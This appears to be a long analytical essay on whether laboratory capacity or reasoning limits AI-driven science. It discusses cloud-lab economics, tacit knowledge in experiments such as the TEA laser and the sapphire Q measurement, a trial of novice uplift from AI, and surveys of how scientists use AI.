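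Cloud labs seem to offer a way to avoid buying the machines, because many customers share them, but their record is mixed. Max Hodak founded Transcriptic in 2012 to let customers order experiments through a web page, and it later merged with another company to become Strateos. The Royal Society of Biology's *What are Cloud Labs?* gives the company's former prices for drug screening, which ranged from over $100,000 for small collections of molecules to over $500,000 for collections of more than 500,000. The larger jobs cost very roughly a dollar a molecule, but few academic groups could have paid for one.

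In April 2023 Strateos announced that it would concentrate on building automated laboratories at its customers' own sites. It presented the change as a response to demand and said it had just finished multimillion-dollar design projects for two of the 20 largest drug companies, which evidently wanted automation in their own buildings.

The machines of the 2010s weren't very different from today's, so poor hardware probably doesn't explain the slow start. Logistics were a bigger problem. One Transcriptic customer had to buy an enzyme from a supplier, ship it to the laboratory and pay for its transfer to suitable tubes. Another found it hard to tell whether a failed experiment was his own fault or the laboratory's. Sorting all this out could take longer than doing the experiment by hand.

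Emerald Cloud Lab, which started two years after Transcriptic, has lasted longer and had about 170 employees in early 2026. Carnegie Mellon hired it to build a cloud lab for the university. One researcher there had used Emerald to repeat years of his PhD experiments in a few weeks. This is impressive, but it overstates how much time the machines saved, because he already knew which experiments were worth doing. Castellanos (2021) reported that the $40 million laboratory would be complete by the summer of 2022, but it was late. Tradeline's *Carnegie Mellon to Open First-Ever Academic Cloud Lab* (2023) still described the opening as upcoming that January.

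Narrower services have done better. Plasmidsaurus began by sequencing plasmids, the small loops of DNA that biologists use to carry genes. Customers post a tube and receive the sequence. Many laboratories now use it instead of their own university's sequencing service, which suggests that scientists will readily give up bench work when a service is cheap, quick and easy to order.

Ginkgo Bioworks is trying to offer both range and convenience. In March 2026 it opened a cloud lab with more than 70 instruments and a chatbot that checks whether the machines can run a procedure and quotes a price (Ginkgo Bioworks, 2026). Its *Full API Reference for AI Agents* lists services in a format an AI scientist can read. One of them, a test of whether a protein can be made in a cell-free extract, costs $39 a sample. In its catalogue for human customers, Ginkgo charges $149 a sample to make and purify a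 small binding protein. Open Enzyme's *Ginkgo Cloud Lab* (2026) records a quote of about $24 a sample for work on 96 yeast strains, but the quote came from the sales chatbot and Open Enzyme hadn't confirmed it.

At these prices, an AI scientist with a modest budget could test dozens of proteins without owning a robot. Speed is a bigger constraint, because the $39 test takes up to ten days. An AI that needed each result before choosing the next experiment might complete only about 36 rounds a year. It would do better to order many samples at once, if its hypotheses were different enough to make that worthwhile.

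Ginkgo's chief executive, Jason Kelly, expects much larger savings. According to the technology investor Sequoia Capital, he says automation can change the cost of research from 95% overhead to 90% reagents and produce ten times as much data per dollar. Taken literally, the percentages imply an even larger, 18-fold saving. If reagents cost $5 out of every $100 and their price stays the same, making them 90% of the total would cut the total to about $5.60. The percentages are probably best read as a goal.

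If that goal is met and reagents make up 90% of the cost, even free robots would save no more than the other 10%. Further savings would have to come from cheaper reagents, smaller volumes or fewer wasted experiments. Avoiding wasted experiments means choosing them well, which is a reasoning problem. GPT-5's search for a cheaper protein mixture aimed to cut reagent costs, though R&D World notes that its figure of $422 per gram covers the ingredients but not the full cost of manufacture.

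### Paying somebody else to do it

An AI scientist can also pay a contract laboratory, where people may do much of the work by hand. In late 2024 White told The Cognitive Revolution that a company could hire a chemist in China or India for about $100,000 a year, including laboratory space and reagents. Such a chemist could make perhaps 20 new molecules a week, which comes to about $100 a molecule over a 50-week year.

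White also compared the prices of simulating and measuring whether a small molecule binds to a protein. An accurate simulation cost $10 to $15 in computing time. Obtaining the molecule and measuring the binding cost about $20, and perhaps as little as $5 for some proteins and molecules. White thinks people often miss that the price of such experiments has fallen about as fast as the price of the calculations.

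Reasoning is worth more when the experiment is expensive. If a simulation costs $12 and a measurement costs $20, simulating every molecule first saves money only if it rules out more than 60% of them without discarding the good ones. If a chemist also has to make each molecule for $100 before measuring it, simulation saves money if it rules out just over 10%. Where a test costs $5, it may be cheaper to skip the simulation and run the test.

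Suppliers offer catalogues of tens of billions of molecules that nobody has made yet but chemists are fairly sure they can make. White said that about 80% of orders succeed. Even at $5 each, nobody could test them all, so some method is still needed to choose which ones to test. White's prices apply to simple molecules early in a drug project. Later, chemists modify one promising molecule in ways that the catalogues don't cover, and each new version costs more.

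Contract laboratories also handle jobs that robots can't, including animal studies. In 2024 White doubted that an AI would order mouse experiments and continue from the results without people closely involved, though he was less doubtful by 2026. Hiring people helps when no suitable robot exists, but it doesn't make a mouse experiment any quicker or much cheaper.

### Public laboratories

Governments have started paying for shared automation. In its call for applications, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) proposed to spend up to $100 million on a network of laboratories that scientists and AI systems could program remotely. In 2026 it awarded $380 million over four years to 20 teams. The Astera Institute, a charity, is adding more than $20 million, according to NSF. The laboratories cover biology, chemistry, metals and electronics, among other fields.

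Boston University received $20 million to expand a cloud lab it set up in 2018. Boston University (2026) says the lab ran 6,000 COVID tests a day during the pandemic, repetitive work that liquid-handling robots do well. Its founding director, Douglas Densmore, wants researchers to be able to describe a biological question and have the system design a suitable experiment. He also wants experiments to move between laboratories when they need different equipment, which would require the laboratories to agree on common standards.

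Public money could help with the break-even problem, because a shared laboratory can spread the price of its machines over many small users. The laboratory could also reserve some capacity for procedures that no company would find profitable to set up. But the average award is only $19 million over four years, less than half the price of the system at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory.

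## Studies of the knowledge that papers leave out

A laboratory machine needs an instruction for every step, and a published paper rarely includes them all. The missing knowledge includes know-how that scientists could never fully explain and information they could have written down but didn't. Researchers often call both kinds tacit knowledge, although more detailed papers could fully supply only the second.

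| What is missing | Example | Could somebody write it down? |
|---|---|---|
| Bodily skill | Judging by touch whether a fragile part sits properly | Only partly |
| Unwritten details of a protocol | How crowded the cells were when the experiment began | Yes, if the scientist knows that the detail matters |
| Unpublished failures | A recipe that several groups tried and abandoned | Yes |
| A community's judgement | Which surprising results are worth repeating | Some of the reasons, but no rule that settles each case |

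Bisht and colleagues argue that a language model can't recover this knowledge by training on more papers, because the papers never contained it. A search tool doesn't help either, since it can find only what somebody has written. They are right about papers, but their argument doesn't establish how much lacking this knowledge limits an AI scientist, or whether the AI could acquire it some other way.

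### Skills that people cannot describe

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) notes that people can ride a bicycle without being able to say how they keep their balance. He argues that cyclists attend to the road while relying on dozens of small muscle movements. Switching attention to the movements spoils the performance, just as a batsman who looks at the bat misses the ball. Skilled people therefore find it hard to describe what they do.

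Polanyi thought recognition worked the same way. Medical students can read lists of symptoms, but they learn to recognise a disease by seeing patients under a teacher's guidance. Much of the interpretation in a wet lab is like this, as when a biologist glances at a dish and sees that the cells are unhealthy.

Polanyi thought some of this knowledge could be recovered. Studies of people's movements can identify parts of a skill, which helps with training. But the learner still has to work out how to combine them, and Polanyi points out that instructions work only because an intelligent pupil fills in what the teacher couldn't say. A machine that learns from examples may be able to fill in some of this too. Programs now recognise faces without anyone having listed the features that distinguish them, so his argument limits written rules more than it limits machines.

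### Building a laser from a paper

In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied how seven British laboratories learned to build one. He interviewed members of each and later visited five North American laboratories that had passed on the technique. The case suited his purpose because the laser either worked or didn't, so success was easy to recognise.

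Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with a laboratory that had a working laser. Collins also heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser.

Some of the gaps were deliberate. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that an article always contained enough to prove you had done the work, but never enough to let anyone else do it. Other scientists answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing, which kept a good deal hidden from those who didn't know what to ask.

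Other gaps existed because the experts themselves didn't know what mattered. One laser worked because of an electrical property of its transformer that people then thought insignificant. In another case, the source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise, which one laboratory found impossibly difficult. Meanwhile, two others had working lasers, one with electrodes filed roughly from templates and the other with electrodes made from lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins estimates that if the laboratories had talked to one another, it could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

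Collins acknowledges that he chose an unusually suitable case. The technique was new, so few of the scientists had learned it during training. He also doesn't rule out that somebody could build the laser from publications. A later article gave scale drawings and part numbers, which suggests that authors could have written down much of the missing detail sooner. Even so, one group that used the article began by telephoning its authors to check the measurements.

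### Silk thread and ear grease

*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes a Moscow measurement that Western laboratories took about 20 years to reproduce. Physicists wanted materials that ring for a very long time when struck, a property they measure by the quality factor, or Q. A Moscow team had reported values of up to 400 million for sapphire, but nobody elsewhere had got above about 50 million.

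The crystal hangs from a thread in a vacuum, and it is hard to stop energy leaking out through the thread. A team from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Russian physicist then worked in Glasgow for a week. Neither visit produced a high Q, or quality factor, which measures how slowly the crystal loses energy. He returned in 1999, and after another week they measured a Q of more than 100 million.

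He used fine silk thread, which he sometimes greased by running it behind his ear. The Russians' book said that a fatty film was important and suggested pork fat, but the right amount could not be put into words. A Glasgow experimenter learned to judge the amount from the band of grease that the thread left on the crystal.

Much of what the Glasgow team learned had little to do with manual skill. The Russian hung the crystal on a very short thread, so the thread was less likely to vibrate in step with the crystal and drain its energy. He also made most of his measurements in a poorer vacuum, which halved the pumping time and allowed more attempts. The team said they mainly learned patience. They had tended to accept a value when several runs gave it, but he would keep making tiny adjustments for days.

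One source of such gaps is what Collins calls mismatched salience, where the expert doesn't realise that the learner needs to be told something and the learner doesn't know to ask. They usually discover the mismatch only by watching each other work.

### None of 193 experiments

The laser and the sapphire are single cases, but a large project in cancer research shows how common missing details are. From 2013 to 2020, the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology tried to repeat key experiments from 53 prominent papers published between 2010 and 2012. In *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*, Errington, Denis and colleagues graded how much they had to ask the original scientists before they could write a complete protocol.

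| Clarification needed | Experiments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% |
| Few | 17 | 9% |
| Some | 77 | 40% |
| Moderate | 60 | 31% |
| Strong | 29 | 15% |
| Extreme | 10 | 5% |

For one experiment in the "few" group, the paper left out the catalogue numbers of the materials and the density of the cells. For one in the "extreme" group, the paper left out the number of cells injected into each mouse and the days on which the scientists took measurements. These details would fit easily into a sentence. Errington and colleagues blame the omissions partly on word limits and authors' views of what is worth reporting. The original scientists were very or extremely helpful for 41% of the experiments, but for 32% they were no help at all or didn't reply.

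A complete protocol wasn't always enough. Once the laboratory work began, 67% of the protocols needed changes, and the teams could make only 41% of those changes. They finished 50 of the 193 experiments. Missing data also held the project back, so the number finished doesn't measure the effect of tacit knowledge alone.

The standard was also strict, because reviewers had to approve each protocol before the work started. A biologist who just wanted to try the experiment would have filled many gaps with their own laboratory's usual practice, as the project's teams sometimes did. But an AI scientist that sends instructions to a machine has to meet a similarly strict standard, because the instructions must include a number for the cell density even if the paper doesn't give one.

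### Failures that nobody published

Journals prefer positive results, so a model that learns from papers encounters few failures. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* reports that 136 of the 158 effects in the repeated experiments were originally positive. The researchers picked experiments that supported each paper's main conclusions, so the share of positive effects across all published results may be lower.

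Bisht and colleagues give the example of battery materials that several groups have tested and abandoned without publishing the results. An AI scientist might rank such a material highly and send it to the laboratory, where it would fail again. In the model of the research loop, these repeated failures lower the hit rate, and better reasoning or faster robots would not prevent them.

Failed experiments are the easiest kind of missing knowledge to write down, and there is some evidence that they are valuable. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which Raccuglia and others trained a model on failed syntheses from unpublished records. The model's suggestions for making new vanadium selenite compounds worked better than those of experienced chemists. The study covers one family of compounds, and fields whose failures are harder to interpret might gain less. A failed synthesis may mean that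 the recipe is wrong or only that somebody made a mistake.

Bisht and colleagues also think that a model can't learn when to abandon a hypothesis if it has read only about hypotheses that worked. They cite simulated discovery tasks in which language models extended known results but consistently missed signs that an earlier hypothesis was wrong. The lack of failures in the training data could explain this, but so could other parts of the models' training. A direct test would be to train two models that differ only in whether their training data includes a large set of failures.

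### Taste and trust

Scientists also have to judge which questions are worth asking and which results to believe. In *The Republic of Science*, Polanyi (1962) says that a scientific community expects a contribution to be plausible, valuable and original. Value depends on accuracy, importance to the wider theory and the interest of the subject. These standards are hard to apply because they conflict. A result has to fit accepted views well enough for people to take it seriously, but depart from them enough to be original.

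Polanyi's example is a 1947 paper by Lord Rayleigh, who reported that hydrogen atoms striking a metal wire gave it astonishing amounts of energy. Physicists could find no fault in the experiment, but they ignored it, and Polanyi thought they had missed nothing. Bisht and colleagues describe a case with the opposite outcome, in which Dan Shechtman observed a pattern in a crystal in 1982 that accepted theory said was impossible. Other scientists were hostile for years, but he later won a Nobel Prize. It would have been hard to tell from the two papers alone which one deserved attention.

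Personal contact can help with that judgement. Collins reports that the Glasgow physicists came to believe the Russian figure after a few days in Moscow, before they had seen any high measurements. They trusted it because they saw how carefully the Russians worked, and that trust kept them going through months of failure. An AI scientist that knows the Russians only from their papers has less evidence to judge by. It could partly make up for this by checking whether other laboratories had reproduced the team's earlier results, but in this case almost none had.

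No single person holds all of this judgement. Polanyi describes it as a network in which each scientist can assess only their own field and its neighbours. Taber, reviewing a later book by Collins, explains that Collins places an important kind of tacit knowledge in society rather than in individuals. Collins says in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021) that science is more like "learning a language or culture" than passing on pieces of information. Language models have learned languages very well from text, so the comparison doesn't entirely favour people over AI. But scientists also decide what to believe in conversations in corridors, on visits and over the telephone.

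Taste is also hard to teach from people's preferences. In FutureHouse's attempt, people agreed poorly when they rated hypotheses, and they rewarded tone and detail. The experts who compared drugs for Robin repeated their choice only 61% of the time when they saw the same pair again, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

That figure limits what a model can learn from one expert's choice. If an expert follows their settled view with probability q, they make the same choice twice with probability q² + (1 − q)². This equals 61% when q is about 73%, assuming all pairs are equally difficult. Two experts with the same views would then agree only 61% of the time. Averaging the choices of more experts would reduce the noise, but it wouldn't remove a shared preference for confident prose.

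AI may also be changing scientists' taste in research problems. Bisht and colleagues think that it draws researchers towards problems with plenty of data and results that are easy to score. They cite a study by Hao and others of 41.3 million papers, in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, while AI adoption narrowed the range of topics by 4.6%. The study gives this view some support, although scientists who adopt AI early may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

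### Scientists who work with their hands

For *Beyond the Desk*, Hou, Cheng and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who do hands-on research, most of them at their workplaces. The participants included neuroscientists who operate on rats, a biochemist, a primate researcher and staff who make fuel capsules for nuclear fusion experiments. Most used AI mainly at their desks, for tasks like writing code and planning. They said they didn't use it more in physical work because the consequences of errors were too serious, devices were hard to use in the laboratory or field, and AI lacked their tacit knowledge.

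The damage an error can do matters even when an AI is usually right. One neuroscientist spends about six months training rats before surgery that can take eight hours or longer. Suppose some advice would save him an hour, but an error would kill the rat and waste 1,000 hours of work. The advice is worth taking only if it is fatally wrong less than once in 1,000 times.

The interviewees mixed several kinds of knowledge when they described what AI couldn't know. The primate researcher can tell about 15 chimpanzees apart by sight, which is a good example of the recognition Polanyi described. A fusion scientist said there is often no clear right or wrong about whether data are good enough, which makes it a matter of judgement. The biochemist said AI couldn't plan her whole experiment because it didn't know how the stations in different rooms fitted together. What it lacked was mostly a floor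 plan and a timetable, which somebody could write down in an afternoon.

The study is small, and most of the interviewees were early in their careers. They described their beliefs about AI, and most had tried it on few physical tasks. The primate researcher found ChatGPT useful for choosing a blade to cut acrylic while he built equipment in the field. Gemini's success in adapting published recipes to Duke's furnace is a stronger counterexample.

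### A trial with 153 novices

Written tests had suggested that AI could help a great deal with laboratory work. According to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether such knowledge helps people with almost no laboratory experience.

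Researchers randomly assigned 77 novices to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants worked without human guidance for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 sessions of four hours. They attempted five tasks that together modelled a virology workflow, and the staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group each participant was in.

Four of the people with language models (5.2%) and five of those without (6.6%) completed all three tasks that formed the core of the workflow. Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Combining the results of all five tasks, they estimate that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit therefore looks likely,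 but the trial doesn't rule out the possibility that the models gave none.

The models helped much more with work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The two trials measured different things, so their ratios aren't strictly comparable, but the difference is large.

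The results of the separate tasks suggest that a lack of manual skill is a poor explanation for the novices' failures. Growing cells depends on sterile technique and on judging cells by eye, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. Yet 55.3% of the novices managed it without AI, far more than Hong and colleagues had expected, and 68.8% did with AI. In the cloning task, the models often gave wrong DNA sequences, which is a failure of analysis. Newer models may do better, and a trained biologist would be more likely to notice the mistakes.

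Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Cell culture is an old technique with many videos, whereas the TEA laser was new and only a few people could demonstrate it. If this explains why the novices did so much better than the physicists, tacit knowledge will hinder AI scientists more when they need a new method than when they use established ones.

### Recordings and notebooks

Rodriques wants recordings of scientists' conversations. These could capture why a group dropped an idea or distrusted a result, so they would help with unpublished failures and with judgement. Video could also convey some bodily skill. Polanyi tells how the spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice but recognised the man in a film that showed him walking.

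Unlike written accounts, recordings can include details that the expert doesn't know are important. A camera in Glasgow would have shown the Russian running the thread behind his ear even if he had never thought to mention it, but not how much grease was enough. Hou and colleagues make a similar point about fusion capsules, which workers judge by feel through a handheld tool. Force sensors might record part of that feeling, but someone would have to build them into the tool.

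There are also practical obstacles to recording laboratory work. The fusion laboratory bans phones and laptops to prevent contamination, and one neuroscientist keeps them out because radio signals may disturb his electrodes. Competing laboratories may not want cameras. Collins suspected that laser builders let visitors look but not take photographs.

Notebooks are a better source than papers for failures and protocol details. The Russian physicist left a crystal in Glasgow, and the team there spent three weeks trying 20 ways of hanging it without getting a high value. He then looked in the Moscow notebooks and found that the crystal was not as good as he had said, so more skill or better reasoning in Glasgow would not have changed the result.

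But people record only what they think is relevant. The Glasgow team began noting in their notebooks whose skin had greased each thread only after finding that some people's grease worked better. Scientists also dislike writing documentation. Hou and colleagues' interviewees described shelves of binders that nobody read, and several wanted an AI to take notes while they worked. The biochemist imagined one that would notice a mistake and warn the next person who reached the same step. Much of this looks achievable without a robot, because it needs only cameras, microphones and a model that can summarise.

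### Written skills and an agent's own experiments

An agent "skill" is a set of written instructions, sometimes with code, that an AI agent loads when it is relevant to a task. A laboratory could write one that covers its floor plan, the quirks of its furnace and the suppliers whose reagents vary. This would address most of the biochemist's complaint. The notes in Anthropic's hardware standard provide similar information for individual machines.

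Skills suffer from mismatched salience, because whoever writes one will leave out details they don't realise matter. Skills can also spread errors. The laboratory that believed laser electrodes needed precise machining would have put this in its skill and passed the error on to every agent that loaded the file. One safeguard is to have another laboratory follow the skill without other help and record where it gets stuck. A skill for taste could list Polanyi's standards and give examples, but the agent would still have to weigh those standards in each new case.

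An agent that runs its own experiments doesn't need anyone to have the knowledge already. By varying the precision of the electrodes, it could have discovered that banister rail was good enough. It can also record every failure, as the A-Lab's software does.

Collins suggests that scientists should report how hard an experiment was. In his imagined example, a result first took 165 runs over 17 months and now takes about seven runs for each new sample. A reader would know not to give up after ten failures. People may find such a report embarrassing, but an autonomous laboratory could produce one from its logs.

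This approach can only test variables that the equipment can control. A machine can test the effect of temperature if it can set the temperature, but it will not discover the value of ear grease unless somebody has given it a way to vary the grease. The agent also has to revise its views when the results call for it, which agents in earlier tests often failed to do. Finally, an experiment can show that a result is true without showing that it was worth finding, and a field may take decades to judge that, as it did with Shechtman's crystal.

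### Why better robots or better reasoning alone would fall short

A single experiment usually needs both bodily skill, which looks like a problem for robotics, and judgement, which looks like a problem for reasoning. To repeat the sapphire measurement, the Glasgow team had to handle a greased thread, know what the notebook recorded about the crystal, and have a reason to persist. A robot with perfect hands would have solved only the first problem. A better reasoner might have worked out from physics that a short thread was safer, but not how much grease to use or that the crystal was poor.

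Details missing from a protocol are a problem of neither reasoning nor laboratory automation. If a paper doesn't give the cell density, a language model can only guess it, and a liquid handler will accurately use the guessed value even if it is wrong. Asking the original scientist may be easier than improving the model or the liquid handler.

Automation can also turn bodily skill into written settings. Collins lists ready-made machines among the ways a difficult procedure becomes routine. When an engineer finds the settings that let a liquid handler dispense glycerol, numbers for speed and waiting time replace a person's feel for the liquid, and another laboratory with the same machine can copy those numbers. But this happens only for procedures that someone has found worth automating, so most of the tacit knowledge in one-off experiments remains unwritten.

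Reasoning can reduce the skill that an experiment requires. The Russians knew that tungsten wire gave even better results than silk, but tungsten needed careful polishing and very exact clamping. They used silk, which was easier to use, for most of their runs and saved tungsten for the final measurement. An AI scientist that planned this way could get useful results from a fairly clumsy robot.

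## What scientists report about their own bottlenecks

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) asked 637 working scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom where their projects get stuck. Their paper, *AI in Science*, combines this survey with about 15 million anonymised interactions with Google's Gemini models and an inventory of 2,690 AI models built for particular scientific tasks, such as predicting the shapes of proteins. Most of the team works at Google or Google DeepMind, and the results fit DeepMind's case for public spending on laboratories.

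### Seven hours a week

Nearly half of the scientists used some form of AI every day. About three-quarters said it saved them time, on average just under seven hours a week. According to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026), that average covers only those who reported a net saving. If the other quarter saved nothing, the average for everyone would be about five hours.

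Most of the saved time went back into research. Sina's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of the study, reports that about a fifth of the saved time went into running experiments and collecting data. This added nearly an hour and a half a week to the roughly eight hours that researchers in many fields already spend on this work. An AI that does only desk work can therefore still add a little laboratory capacity, because it frees researchers to run experiments.

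Scientists spend some of the time they save with AI on checking its output. Codreanu told Hall that 89% of those who save time spend more than a tenth of that time checking, and 46% spend more than a quarter. A quarter of the average saving is about 1.7 hours a week.

*The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), an interview with Codreanu, reports that the share was highest in health and the life sciences. Gamble argues that in physical fields, checking a prediction means running the experiment. If the scientists understood the question that way, the figures partly measure bench work. But little bench work can be done in a couple of hours a week, so most of them were probably thinking of debugging code and looking up facts.

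### The stage that holds them back

Codreanu and colleagues also asked scientists what most constrains research now. The most common answer was physical experiments and data collection, with 24% of responses overall and 30% in the physical sciences and engineering. This is about as direct as survey evidence gets on whether the laboratory is the bottleneck, but the support is weaker than the ranking suggests, since three-quarters of the scientists named something else. The sample included computer scientists and social scientists, many of whom don't work in wet labs. The category also includes data collection that laboratory automation wouldn't speed up, such as waiting for people to return a questionnaire.

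About 44% said that in the past two years their main bottleneck had moved towards later stages of the work, such as experiments. According to Hall, about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. In a random sample of 637, each figure would have a margin of error of about four percentage points.

But the scientists weren't sampled at random. Hall notes that they came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. Frequent users probably save more time than their colleagues and collect more untested AI suggestions, so the results may overstate both the hours saved and the growth in backlogs for scientists in general.

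The scientists also answered from memory, and there was no comparison group of scientists without AI. A backlog could grow because a laboratory lost a technician or a grant. AI may also have kept some backlogs from growing longer by helping scientists discard bad hypotheses or test others on a computer.

Codreanu expects discovery to speed up first in fields that can test hypotheses by computation, because the whole research cycle can be done on a computer. He says these fields are still limited by computing power, the cost of large simulations and the quality of data and benchmarks. Judgement also seems to belong on his list, since AI agents doing machine learning research did poorly even though they could run any experiment within their budget.

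### Two readings of a growing backlog

A growing backlog of untested hypotheses could mean that the laboratory is too small to test all the good ones, or that AI has made weak ones easy to produce.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a laboratory used to have ten new hypotheses a month and tested them all, and two would succeed. With AI it has 100 a month but can still test only ten.

| | AI's ideas are as good as the old ones | AI adds only bad ideas |
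|---|---|---|
| New hypotheses a month | 100 | 100 |
| Number that would succeed if tested | 20 | 2 |
| Growth of the backlog a month | 90 | 90 |
| Successes from 10 tests picked at random | 2 | 0.2 |
| Successes from 20 tests picked at random | 4 | 0.4 |
| Successes from 10 perfectly picked tests | 10 | 2 |

The head of either laboratory would report a growing backlog in a survey. Doubling the number of tests brings the first laboratory two more successes a month, which might well pay for a robot, but brings the second only one more every five months. The second laboratory was better off without the AI if its staff can't tell the good ideas from the bad.

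Codreanu told Gamble that the study didn't assess the quality of the hypotheses. He suspects that most are plausible enough to be worth considering, since a scientist put them in the queue. That is reasonable, but plausibility is a low standard, and language models meet it easily. Given the overlap that Bisht and colleagues found, a backlog of 90 hypotheses may also contain far fewer distinct ideas.

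Choosing better which ideas to test helps in both columns of the table, and it helps more when the backlog is longer. So even a backlog full of good ideas is only partly an argument for more laboratory capacity. Codreanu is optimistic that AI could score hypotheses for feasibility, novelty and expected value. He thinks the hard part is deciding how to weigh these against each other, for example when one hypothesis is easy to test but dull and another is expensive to test but might matter a lot.

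The survey gives reason to worry about how scientists now make that choice. Nearly half said AI encouraged safer, more incremental projects in their own work, and according to Sina fewer than three in ten said it made them more willing to take on risky ones. Yet more than 60% said AI had broadened their outlook or their ambitions. The same scientist could read more widely and still pick the project with plenty of data and an easy test.

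### Which experiments a robot could take over

A backlog of excellent hypotheses would not show that laboratory automation is the remedy, because robots may be unable to do the experiments needed to test them. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who has built virtual laboratories run by AI agents, told Hall that automation is still limited to "mostly some chemistry experiments" and becomes much harder with animals. He added that existing automated laboratories can be prohibitively expensive.

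His view matches the trials and prices described earlier. A chemist could plausibly use a shared automated laboratory to clear a backlog of 90 untested catalysts, but a neuroscientist with 90 hypotheses about rats would need more rats or more trained people, or would have to test fewer hypotheses. The survey's published results don't show how many of the backlogged hypotheses are of each kind, which is probably the most useful thing a builder of laboratory robots could learn from such a survey.

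Simulation might replace some of the experiments, but Hall reports that larger and more complex experiments need more complex models, which are hard to get training data for. Collecting that data would mean running many of the experiments first.

### What scientists ask AI to do

Usage records don't depend on memory. Codreanu and colleagues used a classifier to remove private and educational conversations from the Gemini data, kept those from occupations where research is concentrated, and used a second classifier to pick out the scientific work. About 360,000 interactions remained, according to Sina, and quantitative analysis and modelling made up 42% of them.

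The specialised models mostly did other jobs, such as making predictions within one field or generating data. Scientists therefore tend to use a general model for code and writing and a specialised one, such as AlphaFold, for prediction. Both kinds can add to the backlog of laboratory work, since each predicted structure or material is another thing to test.

Anthropic published a similar study, *How scientists use Claude*, in November 2026. It covers 207,049 research sessions, 78,135 of them on Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, according to Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that data analysis accounted for 33.7% of ordinary Claude sessions and 48.1% of Claude Code sessions, although researchers spend an estimated 27.6% of their time on it.

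Anthropic also surveyed 528 researchers and used a language model to judge how well AI could in theory do each research task. A Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), reports that for the fifth of tasks AI should do best, people used Claude two to four times as much as the time spent on those tasks would predict. They hardly used it for the bottom fifth, which includes most physical tasks.

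This agrees with the Google survey about where AI helps, and with what scientists who work with their hands told Hou and colleagues. It is good evidence that AI is better at cognitive work than at laboratory work, but it is poor evidence about the bottleneck, because people use a tool where it works, which may not be where their project is stuck.

The survey of the 528 researchers gives more direct evidence about the bottleneck. They said that having ideas and gathering data matter most for their results, and they used Claude relatively little for either. Having ideas is cognitive work and gathering data is often physical, so the survey partly supports both sides of the dispute over whether reasoning or laboratory work is the limit. The low use of AI for ideas also counts slightly against the view that AI has flooded science with hypotheses, though one session can produce a hundred of them.

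In *Science at the Frontier*, OpenAI's Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists and found a different mix of uses. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's use. The findings on data analysis differ from Google's and Anthropic's, perhaps because of differences in the products, the users or how each company sorted the messages. Scientists exploring a new direction often asked the AI what to investigate. Once they were working on a specific question, they usually supplied the idea and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it.

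These scientists asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests, and more often when the task needed more expertise. This captures only some of their checking, because the chats don't record when a scientist tests an AI's suggestion at the bench. Of those who answered a survey, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, but all of them had enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers, so few were likely to disagree.

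### Output sixteen times higher

Anthropic's study also uses an economic model to estimate how much AI could raise research output. In statistics and computer science, estimated output roughly doubles with current AI and rises 15- or 16-fold if AI takes over every non-physical step. Laboratory work keeps the gains smaller in biology and chemistry, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026).

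Amdahl's law helps interpret these numbers, although Anthropic's model may work differently. Speeding up everything except physical work can multiply output by 16 only if physical work is at most about 6% of the total. If physical work is half of the total, output can at most double.

Anthropic's researchers present these figures as scenarios, not forecasts. The scenarios also aren't evidence that laboratories are the bottleneck in biology. They assume that all the non-physical steps are automated and that people still do the physical ones, so the gains are smaller in laboratory fields. The benefit of better reasoning in those fields depends on whether it also raises the hit rate, which time records don't capture.

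### Measuring the backlog

A better study would examine what is in the backlogs. Laboratories could record each hypothesis when it arises, along with whether a person or an AI proposed it, what experiment it needs and how likely the scientists think it is to be true. Researchers would then track the share of tested hypotheses that turn out to be true. If that share holds steady while the backlog grows, the bottleneck is probably laboratory capacity. A falling share would suggest that weak hypotheses are being selected for testing.

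The scientists presumably chose the best hypotheses in their backlog, so the laboratories should also test some picked at random, as with an AI's rankings. Distinguishing a 20% hit rate in the chosen group from 5% in the random group would take about 75 tests of each. If Ginkgo's $39 protein test could settle the hypotheses, all 150 tests would cost less than $6,000. Hardly anyone would pay for the same comparison in mice that take two years to age.

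Asking scientists to rate the hypotheses would be cheaper than running experiments, and could show whether experts rate AI's ideas lower than people's. But the experts who compared drugs for Robin often reversed their own choices, so the ratings would need checking against some experiments.

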